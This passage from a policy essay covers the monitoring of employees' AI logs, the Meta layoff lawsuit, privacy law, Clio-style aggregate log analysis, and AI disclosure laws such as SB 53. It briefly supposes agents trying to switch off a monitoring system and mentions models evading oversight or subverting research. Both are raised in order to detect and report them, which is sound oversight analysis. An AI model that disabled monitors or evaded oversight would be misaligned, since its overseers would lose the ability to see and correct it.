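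A lawsuit against Meta illustrates how work logs could be used against employees. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000...* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that 26 people facing layoffs accuse the company of using keystroke data, token dashboards and algorithmic rankings to help choose whom to dismiss. The law firm Carlton Fields lists emails, documents and browser history as further alleged sources. The employees had all taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, during which they could not build up a score.

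Meta denies the claims, which remain unproven, and says that people made the decisions. In August the judge said that the claims probably belonged in arbitration and that the record so far had not persuaded him that the employees were likely to win (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

Whatever Meta did, yearly token counts understate AI use by employees who take leave. An employee who uses AI as much per working day as her colleagues but takes four months of leave will record only two thirds as many tokens in a year. Dividing by days worked would correct this, but would mean combining activity logs with leave records, which are also sensitive.

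The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any log that an employer can link to a person, even if codes replace the names. Consent is rarely a valid basis for monitoring employees, because they cannot freely refuse their employer. Companies usually have to show instead that they need the data for a legitimate purpose and that employees' rights do not outweigh that purpose. They must tell staff what they collect and why, collect no more than they need, and assess the risks before any monitoring likely to be intrusive. A company that gathers transcripts to measure research automation cannot simply reuse them to decide whom to dismiss. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people.

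In Germany, employers with an elected works council must involve it before introducing technology that can monitor performance. Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems that evaluate workers count as high-risk, but the duties for that category do not apply yet.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Employers can generally monitor their own systems for business reasons or with employees' consent. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees of larger companies the right to see much of the data their employer holds about them. Most limits are on how employers use the records. The Meta employees rely on laws about family leave, disability and pregnancy, and on the rule against practices that disproportionately harm a protected group without a business need. These laws apply whether a manager or a program ranks employees.

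### Studying logs without reading them

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies sort their internal agent and chat logs with a classifier similar to Clio, a tool that Anthropic's researchers described in 2024. Clio lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading individual conversations.

First, a Claude model briefly summarizes what the user wanted in each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a standard algorithm uses these lists to group the summaries. Claude then writes a title and description for each group, again without private details. Clio discards groups with too few people or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything private. Finally, Clio arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

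Suppose 60 engineers at an AI company ask agents to repair crashed training jobs. Analysts might see a group of requests labeled "diagnose failed training runs", its size and how it grew from month to month, but not that one engineer asked about the same crash nine times.

Discarding small groups of sessions protects people's privacy but also removes rare events. If two agents in a month tried to switch off a monitoring system, their sessions might be placed in a large group about system settings, or in a group too small to be kept. Such incidents matter most for oversight, so a company needs a separate system that searches for them and lets a few authorised people read the records.

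Totals also hide differences between people. METR's transcript study covered seven people, and its most interesting result concerned only one of them. With a minimum group size of ten, the study would have had nothing to report. Aggregation also makes errors harder to find, because an analyst who cannot read the conversations cannot check whether Claude summarised them correctly.

Removing personal details does not remove trade secrets. A group called "test a new way to compress the next model's memory" identifies nobody, but it would be useful to a competitor.

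### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Delaney and colleagues, the framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also send summaries of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text.

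SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a very capable model trained with less computing power could fall outside it. The law also sets no minimum standard for the plan. A company has to describe what it does and follow that description.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must describe to the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the AI Act. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act is not explicit about whether it covers purely internal use.

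None of these rules specifically requires a company to report what share of its research is done by AI or how much AI speeds that research up. A company could comply by carefully describing its safeguards without giving any figures on automation.

### Whether reporting should be mandatory

The case for requiring such figures is that the public bears some of the risk of faster AI research while companies hold nearly all the evidence. Under a voluntary system, each company chooses when to report and what to count, and the company with the most worrying figures has the most reason to withhold them. Governments also need time to respond, and they may already be months behind if they learn about a new model only when it goes on sale.

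Reporting some of the metrics should cost companies little, because they already track research spending for budgets and taxes and plan their use of computing power months ahead. Chan and colleagues think governments should begin with confidential reporting of a few metrics, including research spending, use of computing power, AI's part in major decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research.

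A better objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure the quantity that matters most. METR got very different answers when it applied different reasonable methods to the same Anthropic benchmark data. If a law imposed strict duties at a twofold speed-up, companies would have a strong incentive to pick a method that gave 1.9, and the figure would become less informative than it is now. A duty to hand over existing measurements could even discourage a company from making new ones.

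Reporting also creates risks. Competitors would learn what a company is working on from how it divides its computing power, and a list of what agents may do without approval could help an attacker. Measuring research in more detail means monitoring researchers more closely. Delaney and colleagues point out that reports are useful only if regulators can assess them. A regulator without the expertise to do so might treat a completed form as evidence of safety.

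These objections are strong against requiring companies to estimate research speed-up, but much weaker against confidential reports of spending, computing use and incidents, which companies can define in advance and auditors can check. The public would see only industry totals, but even these reveal something when so few companies do this work. If two companies account for most of a total, each can subtract its own share to closely estimate the other's. Publishing the totals a year late would make them less useful to competitors, but also badly out of date at the current pace of AI research.
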